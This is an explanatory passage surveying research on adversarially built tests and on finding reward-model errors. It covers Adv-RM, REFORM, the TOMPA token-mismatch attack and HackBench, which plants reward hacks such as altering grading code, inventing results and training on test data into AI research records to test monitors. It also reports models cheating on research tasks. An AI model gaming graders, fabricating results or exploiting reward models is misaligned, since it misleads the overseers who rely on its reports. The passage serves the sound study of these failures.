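Wallace and colleagues compared three ways of collecting training data. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without seeing any model's answers. Another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed the checks. The researchers then trained the same starting model on each group's data. For the final test, they and other NLI researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same passages without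 a model's feedback, so that the test wouldn't depend on any one model's errors. They removed 21 hypotheses whose labels people often got wrong.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary data worked best, perhaps because small sets of difficult and varied examples are hard to learn from. After that, more ordinary data helped little, while examples written to fool the retrained model kept raising accuracy. By round 20, the model trained on those examples had reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. Training on examples written to fool the fixed model gave a result between the two. Writers facing the fixed model could keep using whatever had worked before, and they fooled it about equally often throughout. Writers facing the retrained model succeeded less and less often, and their sentences became more complex.

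Wallace and colleagues stopped at round 20 because the gains were levelling off. People scored 93.2% on the same test, and the best model still made more than twice as many errors, even with about 700 training examples for each passage.

The improvement was also mostly confined to the ten passages used in the twenty rounds. On two NLI tests with other texts, all three final models did about as well as the starting model, which had seen none of the new data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that rounds with many more passages could produce a more generally reliable model, but they did not test this.

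Some of the benefit carried over to another model. ALBERT, a newer language model, reached 83.1% when trained on the same ordinary examples and 85.8% when trained on those written against the retrained opponent. That is about 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for the type of model the writers had attacked.

The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, since people took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because a small number of them improved the model more than a large number of ordinary examples. This argument holds only for a developer who plans to collect data for a long time. For one who could pay for only a few rounds, ordinary data would have been cheaper and more effective.

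### Is a test made from one model's errors fair?

Suppose two equally accurate systems, A and B, each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, including 20 that both miss. On a test made up of the questions A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, and on a test made up of the questions B missed, the scores are reversed.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much this matters in practice. They took four existing test sets, rather than paying people to write new examples, and used an algorithm to remove the questions that were easy for a chosen model, which they called the adversary. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions, drops the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats. They ran it with each of 18 models as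 the adversary, then evaluated all 18 on every filtered test set.

Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary, partly because their scores were now so close that a few questions could decide it. Models dropped several places on tests filtered with their own base model, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. Filtering with strong adversaries also left a larger share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on the most disputed answers.

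Filtering existing questions is different from having people write new ones, and Phang and colleagues had too few human-written test sets to draw firm conclusions about those. Nie and colleagues did find a similar effect, however. With the same training data, RoBERTa beat XLNet, another language model of the time, on ordinary NLI tests and the first round of Adversarial NLI. XLNet did better on the second and third rounds, for which people wrote examples to fool RoBERTa.

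Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, worry that such tests reward developers for building models that are "different without being better". A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the model the writers had to fool, or just by making different ones, which the test is unlikely to cover. Bowman and Dahl also point out that collecting only a model's failures can remove whole skills from a test. If that model handles negation well, for example, the test may contain hardly any negation, and a later model that handles it badly will not score lower.

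Using several adversaries reduces the bias against any one of them, so Kiela and colleagues used two models with different architectures for the fourth round of Adversarial NLI. But Phang and colleagues note that combining adversaries would not remove the excess of disputed questions, which appeared with every model they used. Bowman and Dahl propose running a competition alongside an ordinary test. People would try to fool each of several systems, and the organisers would compare how hard each one is to fool. That seems fairer, because people would look for each system's own errors.

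Defenders of these tests value them for reasons other than ranking. Kiela and colleagues argue that in critical uses, a system's worst case matters more than its average. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled the Adversarial NLI development sets by the type of reasoning each item requires, so that developers could see where a model was weak. Over twenty rounds, Wallace and colleagues showed that examples that fool a model can also be good training data, at least for the passages the writers worked on.

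This defence is convincing for a developer who is about to train a policy against one particular reward model, because the developer needs to find that model's errors even if the test would be unfair for comparing it with other models. Nie and colleagues expected their procedure to extend to systems that rank items, as reward models do. But Bowman and Dahl's concern about missing skills still applies. A test made only from the old model's failures has few cases that the old model handled well, so the developer will need an ordinary test to notice if retraining damages one of those abilities.

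## A second reward model used to find the first one's errors

People wrote the examples in Adversarial NLI, and other people checked each one that seemed to fool the model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) automates both steps. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores well and another scores very badly. The second model's low score replaces the human check.

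The method works because separately trained reward models can make different mistakes. If two of them give a response very different scores, at least one must be wrong. Adv-RM treats the higher score as the wrong one. This worked well for the strange text its search produces, but it would be a poor rule for disagreements in general.

### How the search works

The reward model under attack is the target, and $R_1(x,y)$ is its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second reward model's score is $R_2(x,y)$. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attack policy, $\pi_{\text{adv}}$, with the objective

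$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for the weight $\lambda$. The attack policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for that model's ordinary responses to the same prompt.

With a weight of 8 on the second reward model's score, a response that scores +1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns a reward of 1 − 8 × (−2) = 17. A response that scores +1 with both earns 1 − 8 = −7. The policy therefore learns to write text that the target scores high and the second model scores very low.

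A simpler objective would reward any difference between the two reward models' scores, even when both rate a response as good. It would treat scores of +4 and +1 the same as scores of +1 and −2, because both pairs differ by 3. The objective used here, with a weight of 8, gives the first pair −4, so it does not train the policy to produce such responses.

Without the threshold, a response that scores −2 with the target and −3 with the second reward model would earn 22, more than any of the examples above, even though both models correctly rate it as bad. Bukharin and colleagues designed the reward so that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

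The threshold is fairly low, though. Once a response passes it, each extra point from the target adds 1 to the reward, while each point lower from the second reward model adds 8. The search therefore finds responses that the target rates above average, but not necessarily the highest-rated ones, which a strongly optimised policy would favour.

After training, a filter keeps only the responses that pass the threshold and whose weighted difference, $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average for ordinary responses. If the values for ordinary responses followed a bell curve, only about 2.5% of them would be above this cut-off. If those values had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, for example, the cut-off would be a weighted difference of about 15.7, and the response that earned 17 would exceed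 it.

### A test with a known right answer

To measure how often the attacks worked, Bukharin and colleagues first used a gold reward model, one whose scores the experimenters treat as the true preference. Gao and colleagues had used the same arrangement in 2023 to study reward hacking. The gold model, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, relabelled a set of response pairs, and two smaller reward models were trained on the new labels. One became the target and the other the second reward model. They differed only in the order of their training data.

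Under a strict test, an attack succeeded if the target scored it above the average ordinary response and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, making four attempts at each and submitting the one with the largest weighted difference. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, never succeeded, even with many more attempts.

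Ordinary reward hacking rarely produced such clear errors. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the target alone for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and only 1.3% of its responses passed the strict test. Many were good answers with quirks such as too much formatting. So Adv-RM finds clear errors much more effectively than training for too long does, but some of the outputs it finds may be ones that a normal policy would take a long time to reach, if it ever did.

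The method succeeded less often when any of three parts was removed or changed. On the training prompts, the full method passed the strict test 93% of the time. The rate fell to 73% without the filter and to 16% with equal weights for the two reward models. Without the threshold, no attack succeeded, presumably because the policy could get a high reward by writing text that both models scored low.

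### Attacks on three public reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. They had no gold model here, so they used people and two large language models as judges. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacking response to the one it was paired with and the judge preferred the other.

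| Target | Second reward model | Confirmed by people | Confirmed by DeepSeek-R1 | Confirmed by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | An unreleased NVIDIA model | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The four human annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them. With so few samples, the 83% and 79% have standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points, so they don't show that one model is harder to attack than the other. The annotators confirmed only 13% to 24% of the attacks from TextFooler and over-trained policies, depending on the target.

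Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B could give a high score to a long text that had gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B overrated text without punctuation.

The attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and Bukharin and colleagues found no transfer between the two Nemotron models. Their method partly explains the lack of transfer, because the search against Nemotron 340B looked for text that Llama-Nemotron 70B scores very low, and such text could hardly get a high score from Llama-Nemotron 70B. The failure of attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B to transfer to Nemotron 340B is better evidence that the models' weaknesses differ, because that search used a third model for comparison.

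A tester who relied on Llama 405B would have concluded that about three in four attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B failed, but people confirmed that most had succeeded. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial text can fool the judging model too. Llama 405B and the target are both Llama models, so they may share a weakness, but the experiment did not test for one.

The scoring rules also differed. A model judge saw each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same response both times, so an inconsistent judge would confirm fewer attacks. Human judges didn't have to meet this requirement, but they could call a tie, which would also lower the share of attacks confirmed.

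Model judges can also confirm too many attacks, not just too few. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model, while people confirmed about 20% and Llama 405B 2%. Newer judges may come closer to human verdicts, but the comparison shows why a tester who replaces the human judge with a model needs to check a sample of the model's verdicts against people's.

### Training pairs without new human labels

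Adv-RM pairs each successful attack with an ordinary response that the target scores above its average for the prompt, and labels the attack as the worse of the two. The target scores the attack higher, so the label contradicts the target's ranking. A developer adds about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch with the usual loss.

No person checks these pairs, so a mistake by the second reward model becomes a wrong label. If the second model badly underrates a good but unusual response, the new reward model will learn to underrate it too. In the test with the gold model, nearly all the labels would have been right. People failed to confirm about a fifth of the attacks against Nemotron 340B, so automatic labels for those pairs would have been doubtful.

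*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also trains a policy to find responses with high scores, but doesn't treat them all as bad, because some deserve their scores and marking those as bad would add wrong labels. A response counts as suspicious if it scores higher than the answer people preferred, but the reward model's internal representations of the two differ in a direction that doesn't match the usual difference between preferred and rejected answers.

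Bukharin and colleagues repeated the cycle, attacking each new reward model and adding the successful attacks to the data. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. This is a convenient stopping rule, but a failed search rules out only the errors it could have found. Two rounds also gave the best results in policy training, and further rounds added little.

The team trained the repaired reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and did not repair the three public models. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Their peak quality, as measured by the gold model, was only slightly higher. A developer who always stopped training at the right moment would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. But finding that moment requires reliable judgements of quality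 throughout training, and most developers don't have a gold model to provide them.

The repair raised the overall RewardBench score only from 83.29 to 83.99, with a gain of almost 3 points on difficult chat questions and a loss of about 1 point on easy ones. A developer choosing between the two reward models by this benchmark could reasonably have considered them equal, even though one supported much longer training. As in the earlier example with 1,000 candidate outputs, the errors that mattered had little effect on the average.

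Adding around 1,000 pairs built from attacks to the training data gave the best performance, and performance fell with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. Their RRM baseline avoids searching for attacks by pairing responses with random responses to other prompts. It was a strong competitor, but training with Adv-RM was more stable, and developers could combine the two.

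The search also takes a lot of compute. Ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Adv-RM with two rounds took 672. Each round uses as much compute as ordinary training, because it trains an attack policy (192 hours) and then a new reward model (32 hours). Checking that the attack now fails would take another search, adding 192 GPU-hours. Guided decoding, which steers an existing language model word by word, avoids training an attack policy.

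*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* extends the approach from reward models that score whole responses to ones that check reasoning step by step. The checker trains against an opponent, because fixed examples of faulty reasoning would leave it poorly prepared for errors that are unfamiliar or harder to spot.

### How well disagreement predicts bad responses

Adv-RM relies on the inference that a response is bad if two reward models disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by comparing disagreement with the gold model's score. For responses from the attack policy, the correlation was −0.70, so more disagreement usually meant lower quality. For ordinary responses it was −0.05, practically no relationship. They concluded that disagreement is informative when a search has driven it far above its normal level, but that it can't separate good ordinary responses from bad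 ones.

The figure of −0.70 is hard to interpret exactly because Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both plain disagreement and the weighted difference $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, and don't specify which one they compared with the gold score. With $\lambda$ at 8 or more, the weighted difference is mostly the second reward model's score with the sign reversed. If that is what they compared, the correlation might show little more than that the second reward model recognises terrible text.

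Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had earlier found that ensemble disagreement, the spread of scores among several separately trained models, was only a weak signal of error. They fine-tuned several reward models from one language model, and the correlation between disagreement and the size of the errors was never higher than 0.36. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the reward models were too similar because they shared a starting point. They could only choose from existing comparisons, and noted that newly synthesised ones, which Adv-RM makes, might be more informative.

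*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) tested disagreement among five models that predict which of two responses is better. A language model supplied the right answers. On ordinary comparisons, the five models' average prediction was correct 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Disagreement clearly gives some information about errors, but even where it was greatest, the average prediction was right more often than not, so automatically reversing it would have introduced more errors than it fixed.

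Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies to search for errors. The first writes a response, and the second reads it and writes an alternative that makes the five models disagree about which is better. The first learns to write responses that make this difficult. The researchers flagged any pair with more disagreement than 90% of the pairs from untrained policies. Training raised the share of pairs that were both flagged and wrongly ranked from 4.4% to 9.6%, but only 29.7% of the flagged pairs from the trained policies were wrongly ranked.

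That is far below the 79% to 100% that people confirmed for Adv-RM, probably for two reasons. Adv-RM accepts a disagreement only when the second reward model's score is extremely low and the target's is above average. It also attacks a single model, whereas Formenti and colleagues counted errors in the average of five, and averaging had already cancelled some of the individual mistakes. They therefore treat flagged pairs as candidates for labelling, not as labels. They have not yet tested whether correcting these errors makes the models more reliable.

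The flag also missed most errors. The trained policies' pairs had an error rate of 19.4%, and the untrained policies' pairs had a higher rate of 34.3%, but only about one in eight of those errors in the untrained policies' pairs had enough disagreement to be flagged. The cut-off flags one pair in ten by design, so this is hardly better than flagging pairs at random.

### Errors that both reward models make

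Like ReQueST's uncertainty queries, Adv-RM can miss a bad response that all the reward models rate highly, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. This problem is more serious the more errors the models share.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models share some important errors. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, those built from a different language model scored its picks clearly lower than it did. The gap was smaller for reward models built from the same language model, so they would be less useful for exposing its errors.

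Even the more varied groups shared faults. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the combined score of five reward models, each from a different starting model. A chat assistant formatted about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Each reward model in the group rewarded the same habit, so combining them didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues think that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

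These habits are less bizarre than gibberish or missing punctuation, and a search for disagreement is likely to miss them. Adv-RM may still reduce some of them indirectly. In the experiment with the gold model, policies trained on the repaired reward model showed little of the usual growth in response length.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that no calculation based only on reward models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose two reward models both give a response a score of 2. Its true quality might be 2, in which case both are right, or −1, in which case both overrate it by 3. The scores are identical in the two cases. The proof covers any number of models and any error they all share.

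Low disagreement can even accompany a higher risk. Suppose each of $J$ models makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is specific to model $j$, and all these parts are independent. If $\bar{e}$ is the error of the models' average score and $D$ is their disagreement, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j)$$

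An error that two models share adds to the error of their average score but not to their disagreement. If the shared error has a variance of 0.9 and each model's specific error has a variance of 0.1, their expected disagreement is 0.05, and the error of their average score has a variance of 0.95. If the models share no error and their specific errors have a variance of 1, both values are 0.5. The pair that agrees more therefore has almost twice the error variance in its average score.

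Finding a common error therefore requires either outside judgments or an assumption about how the models err. A stronger model can provide the judgments, but Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in its scores look exactly like an error shared by all the models being tested. They recommend using two outside checks that work differently, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct and a separate judging model. Two judging models may not be enough. In Afrin and Shihab's comparison, the scores of two judging models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no exact test exists. For open-ended prompts, the remaining option is human judgment, which can expose an error common to all the reward models unless people make the same mistake.

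## Readable failures, nonsense strings and planted faults

Adv-RM relied on a second reward model's low score to establish that a response was bad. Researchers can avoid that step by building test cases whose right answer is known in advance. They can steer a model that has learned to write bad responses, search for meaningless strings, or insert a fault into honest work. Labeling these cases takes little effort, but they may not resemble the errors that training a policy would expose or that occur in use.

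### Steering a model that writes bad answers

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that looks for responses that clearly belong to one class, preferred or not preferred, but that the reward model scores as if they belonged to the other.

To meet the first condition, they swap the labels in a set of human comparisons and train a policy on the result. This policy learns to write the type of response that people rejected, so REFORM treats whatever it writes as bad. To meet the second, they use guided decoding. The policy proposes its five most likely next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The reward model scores the text so far with each of the five added, and the program chooses among them with the rule

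$$\arg\max_{v}\; \Big[\, r_\phi(x, [y_{<i}, v]) + \alpha \log \pi_{-}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \Big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ the text so far, $v$ a candidate token, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{-}$ the policy trained on swapped labels. The weight $\alpha$ keeps the text fluent, much as $\lambda$ kept ReQueST's trajectories realistic.

The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its score for half a sentence is only a rough guide to the score of the finished text. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this because estimating the final score at every token would take too much computation, and because the approximation had worked in earlier experiments.

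REFORM also runs the search in reverse. A policy trained on the original labels writes good responses, and the program steers it towards low scores:

$$\arg\min_{v}\; \Big[\, r_\phi(x, [y_{<i}, v]) - \alpha \log \pi_{+}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \Big]$$

The paper has a plus sign before $\alpha$ here, which would favour unlikely words. Its published code favours likely words, so the minus sign is correct.

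The policy trained on swapped labels depends only on the human comparisons, so a developer can reuse it after retraining the reward model, whereas Adv-RM trains a new attacker each time.

### Can the label be wrong?

When a label is based on how a response was generated, it is only as reliable as the policy that generated the response. Pathmanathan and Huang checked a sample using two models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, so that the result would not depend on one model's bias, but no person checked the labels. The models rated how harmful each response was on a scale from 1 to 5, and a new response counted as belonging to its class if its rating was close to the original's.

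REFORM's printed examples show why a person might disagree with what it counts as an error. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The answer people preferred suggests glitter or confetti and scores 3.23, and the rejected answer suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.73. REFORM's supposedly good response is a refusal full of broken words, scoring −3.56. This counts as an error because the refusal is supposed to score higher than the rejected answer. But the question is fairly harmless, and someone could reasonably think the reward model was right.

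In another example, a user asks how to steal personal data. The preferred answer, the rejected answer and REFORM's variant all comply. The variant scores 6.03, compared with 3.38 and 2.84 for the human-labelled answers, although it is as harmful as they are and badly misspelt. The high score is a confident error, but the corrected pair would teach the reward model to prefer one harmful answer to another, and the clearest difference between them is the spelling.

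### Errors that were easy to find anyway

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with two methods that don't use the reward model when generating text. One asks a language model to alter a response at random, and the other asks it to make the response better or worse in one specified respect. REFORM was clearly better at finding good responses with low scores. The two simpler methods also worked for finding bad responses with high scores, and REFORM missed some of these. It found more of them when the policy proposed ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable.

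So the method's clearest advantage was in finding missed good outputs, which usually do less damage than confident errors.

The repair used variants of only 5% of the training pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang chose the pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ranked correctly by the widest margin, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training most. They generated a good and a bad variant for each pair, then kept a good variant only if it scored below the original bad response and a bad variant only if it scored above the original good one. They then trained a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

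The experiments used two sets of human comparisons about helpfulness and safety. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless set supplied 42,537 training pairs and PKU BeaverTails supplied 75,077, although a table in the same paper lists the second figure as 73,907. The new pairs enlarged each set by 10%, or exactly two variants for every selected pair, so either the filter removed nothing or the researchers repeated the search until every attempt succeeded. RRM, which pairs responses with answers to other prompts, made the training sets eight times as large.

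To test the repaired models, the researchers had Llama 3 70B alter responses in four ways:

- padding them with unnecessary words
- capitalising harmful words
- repeating harmful words
- misspelling harmful words

The measure was the percentage drop in win rate after each change, where the win rate is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. If a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly before the change and 56% after it, the drop is 20%. On average, the drop was smaller for REFORM's models than for ordinary reward models or RRM, though capitalisation was a partial exception.

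The formula for the drop alters only the preferred response, so it measures whether a good answer keeps its rank when garbled, but not whether garbling can lift a bad answer above a good one. The test therefore provides little evidence that the repair removed confident errors.

The repair slightly lowered the win rate on unaltered responses, from 63.28% to 62.69% on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each set, these are net losses of 3 and 9 pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. But when Pathmanathan and Huang tried to save compute by training the existing reward model on only the new pairs, without mixing in ordinary comparisons, its win rate on BeaverTails fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing.

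Answers from policies trained on the repaired reward models, and answers selected with those models by best-of-16, were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful according to Gemini. Pathmanathan and Huang explain that a reward model that tolerates garbled text doesn't produce policies that write it because training keeps a policy near its starting model, and best-of-$n$ selection only ranks what that model writes. If the starting model writes clean text, the reward model only scores clean text. This reassures a developer about the repair, but it also weakens the case for it, because garbled variants would then be rare in training too.

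### Strings with no meaning at all

*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents TOMPA (token mapping perturbation attack), an attack whose outputs need not be readable. A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a number, and different model families use different numbering. Normally, a training program converts the policy's tokens into text, then splits that text again with the reward model's tokenizer. TOMPA skips both steps and feeds the policy's token numbers straight into the reward model. If a number stands for "cat" in the policy's numbering and a fragment of code in the reward model's, the policy outputs "cat" and the reward model receives the code.

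Reinforcement learning then runs almost as usual. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, the reward model scores the mismatched tokens, and each response gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

where $R_i$ is the score of response $i$. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. The policy can then discover any token pattern that raises the score, whether or not the pattern means anything. The search uses only the scores, so it works without access to the reward model's parameters or to a second reward model.

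Zhang and colleagues trained attacking policies on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They attacked two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, which ranked first and sixth on the benchmark RewardBench 2. For each reward model, they used a policy from the other family so that the numbering would not match. They tested the trained policies on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each.

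| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Average score of random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Average score of TOMPA's strings | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Random strings that beat GPT-5's answer | 0% | 1% |
| TOMPA strings that beat GPT-5's answer | 98% | 98% |

The winning strings for the Qwen-based model repeat scraps of Chinese, Arabic and program code. Those for the Llama-based model consist mostly of reserved tokens, which a tokenizer sets aside for special purposes. Any overseer would quickly see that GPT-5's answers are better, so the labels are about as certain as labels can be.

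The random strings rule out the simple explanation that the reward models give high scores to any unfamiliar input. Scores also depended on length. When Zhang and colleagues cut the strings produced by training to fewer than 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave them low or negative scores. The Llama-based model gave them about 7 at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048. Training had rewarded only complete strings, which may explain the low scores for shorter versions.

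### Would a policy ever write them?

Zhang and colleagues argue that such strings matter because policy training optimises the reward model's score, so any input that raises the score is a potential target. People who design tests by hand tend to try long, flattering or persuasive answers, and probably wouldn't think of these patterns. The attack also succeeded on the top-ranked reward model, so a good benchmark result doesn't protect against it.

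Ordinary training might never lead to these strings, because it usually includes the conversion to text that TOMPA removes. The reported scores all come from tokens fed directly to the reward model, so they don't show whether a string would keep its score after conversion to text and back. Reserved tokens in particular do not occur in ordinary writing.

The training curves also support the objection. At the start, the mismatched tokens scored about −17 with the Llama-based model, and their average score rose slowly for the first 500 steps. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers that already score well. To reach the winning strings, it would probably have to pass through nonsense that scores much worse, and training pushes it away from low scores. The penalty for drifting from the starting model would hold it back further. The proof by Shang and colleagues about rare outputs covers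 this situation.

The objection is weaker for short strings. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models acting as judges gave an answer a high score because someone had added the word "Solution" or a single colon. A policy could easily find those by chance. Reward models also have uses other than training. Pathmanathan and Huang mention ranking content, where people may deliberately alter the text they submit, and no penalty keeps that text close to what a starting model would write. They would still have to submit text rather than token numbers.

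On balance, the nonsense strings are strong evidence that a response can score very highly and mean nothing, but weak evidence about what a policy will do. A developer with limited time for repairs should probably spend it on errors in plausible answers. Checking whether the strings survive conversion to text would be an easy way to find out if they deserve more attention.

### When natural cases are too rare

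Planting a fault in honest work also produces a case with a known answer. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Autoresearch* to test monitors, which are language models that read the record of another model's work and point out misconduct. The work was machine-learning research, such as training a language model within a fixed compute budget. A program scores the final result, and the model doing the research can raise its score by cheating, for example by training on the test data. A monitor that treats such a step as legitimate makes the same type of mistake as a reward model that overrates a bad response.

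Li and colleagues first tried to collect natural cases of cheating by having GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 carry out 13 research tasks. The models rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and then only in a few ways, such as inventing results or reporting only the best random seeds. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the records for suspicious steps, and people checked what it flagged. This produced 41 records with natural hacks.

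To cover more types of hack, they listed eight, including altering the grading program, leaving out bad results and exploiting what the scoring formula measures. GLM-5.2 took a real record, inserted commands that carried out one of them, and changed the later outputs that the hack would have affected. For instance, if the inserted command replaces a results file, a later command that opens the file has to show the new numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked that each insertion was really a hack and that the record remained consistent, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed. The 128 planted records and 41 natural ones make up the HackBench benchmark.

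The median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and only one of the commands is a hack. The monitor has to return the numbers of the hacking commands. Precision is the share of the commands it names that are hacks, and recall is the share of the hacks that it names. The main score, $F_1$, combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

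If a record has one hacking command and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and $F_1$ is about 67%.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average $F_1$ of 64.9%, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.5%. The other six models scored below 53%. GLM-5.2 came last with 32.3%, although it had planted the hacks itself. The two models that had checked the insertions scored 52.5% and 50.9%. Judging whether a given command is a hack is evidently much easier than finding a hack among hundreds of commands.

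### Planting a fault is not searching for an error

Adv-RM and REFORM keep a case only if the reward model gets it wrong. HackBench keeps a planted hack whether or not a monitor finds it, so the benchmark can measure how often monitors miss hacks of these types. Because planted cases weren't chosen based on any monitor's failures, HackBench avoids much of the unfairness that Phang and colleagues found in tests built from one model's errors.

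However, planting covers only the faults somebody thought of. HackBench contains eight types of hack, so it may never expose a monitor's blind spot for a ninth. Even within the eight types, GLM-5.2 wrote hacks that fitted the description and did not search for versions that a particular monitor would miss. A policy trained against that monitor would be rewarded for finding them.

The types of hack are realistic. Li and colleagues took their examples from hacks in research records, and similar ones have occurred elsewhere. PostTrainBench, a benchmark for training language models, had to recheck its leaderboard after agents built training data around test questions. The hacks fit less naturally into the records, because all the original commands stay in place. After faking a perfect result, for example, the agent goes on working as though it still had the old one. This might help a monitor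 find the hack, or it might make the hack harder to spot because nothing else in the record looks dishonest.

The natural cases are also a biased sample. Human checkers never saw the hacks that GPT-5.6 Sol missed during screening, so the 41 records probably contain too few of the hacks that language models find difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the monitors tested. Every record in HackBench contains a hack, so the results don't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm about a completely honest record.

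The most direct test of whether planting works would be to compare the monitors' scores on natural and planted hacks, but Li and colleagues report each score only as an average over all 169 records. Claude Opus 5's average of 64.9% could in principle come from 86% on planted hacks and 0% on natural ones, or from 54% on planted hacks and 100% on natural ones. Li and colleagues have released both sets of records with labels, so other researchers could calculate the separate scores. But the comparison would be rough because there are only 41 natural cases. If scores on individual records have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 7 points, and only a gap of about 14 points or more would be convincing.

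## Searching for biases that can be stated in words

Adv-RM and REFORM find individual answers that a reward model misjudges. A developer may also want a general description of the mistake, such as "it gives higher scores to answers with more bold text". Such a description also covers untested answers, and a person can read it and decide whether the mistake matters.

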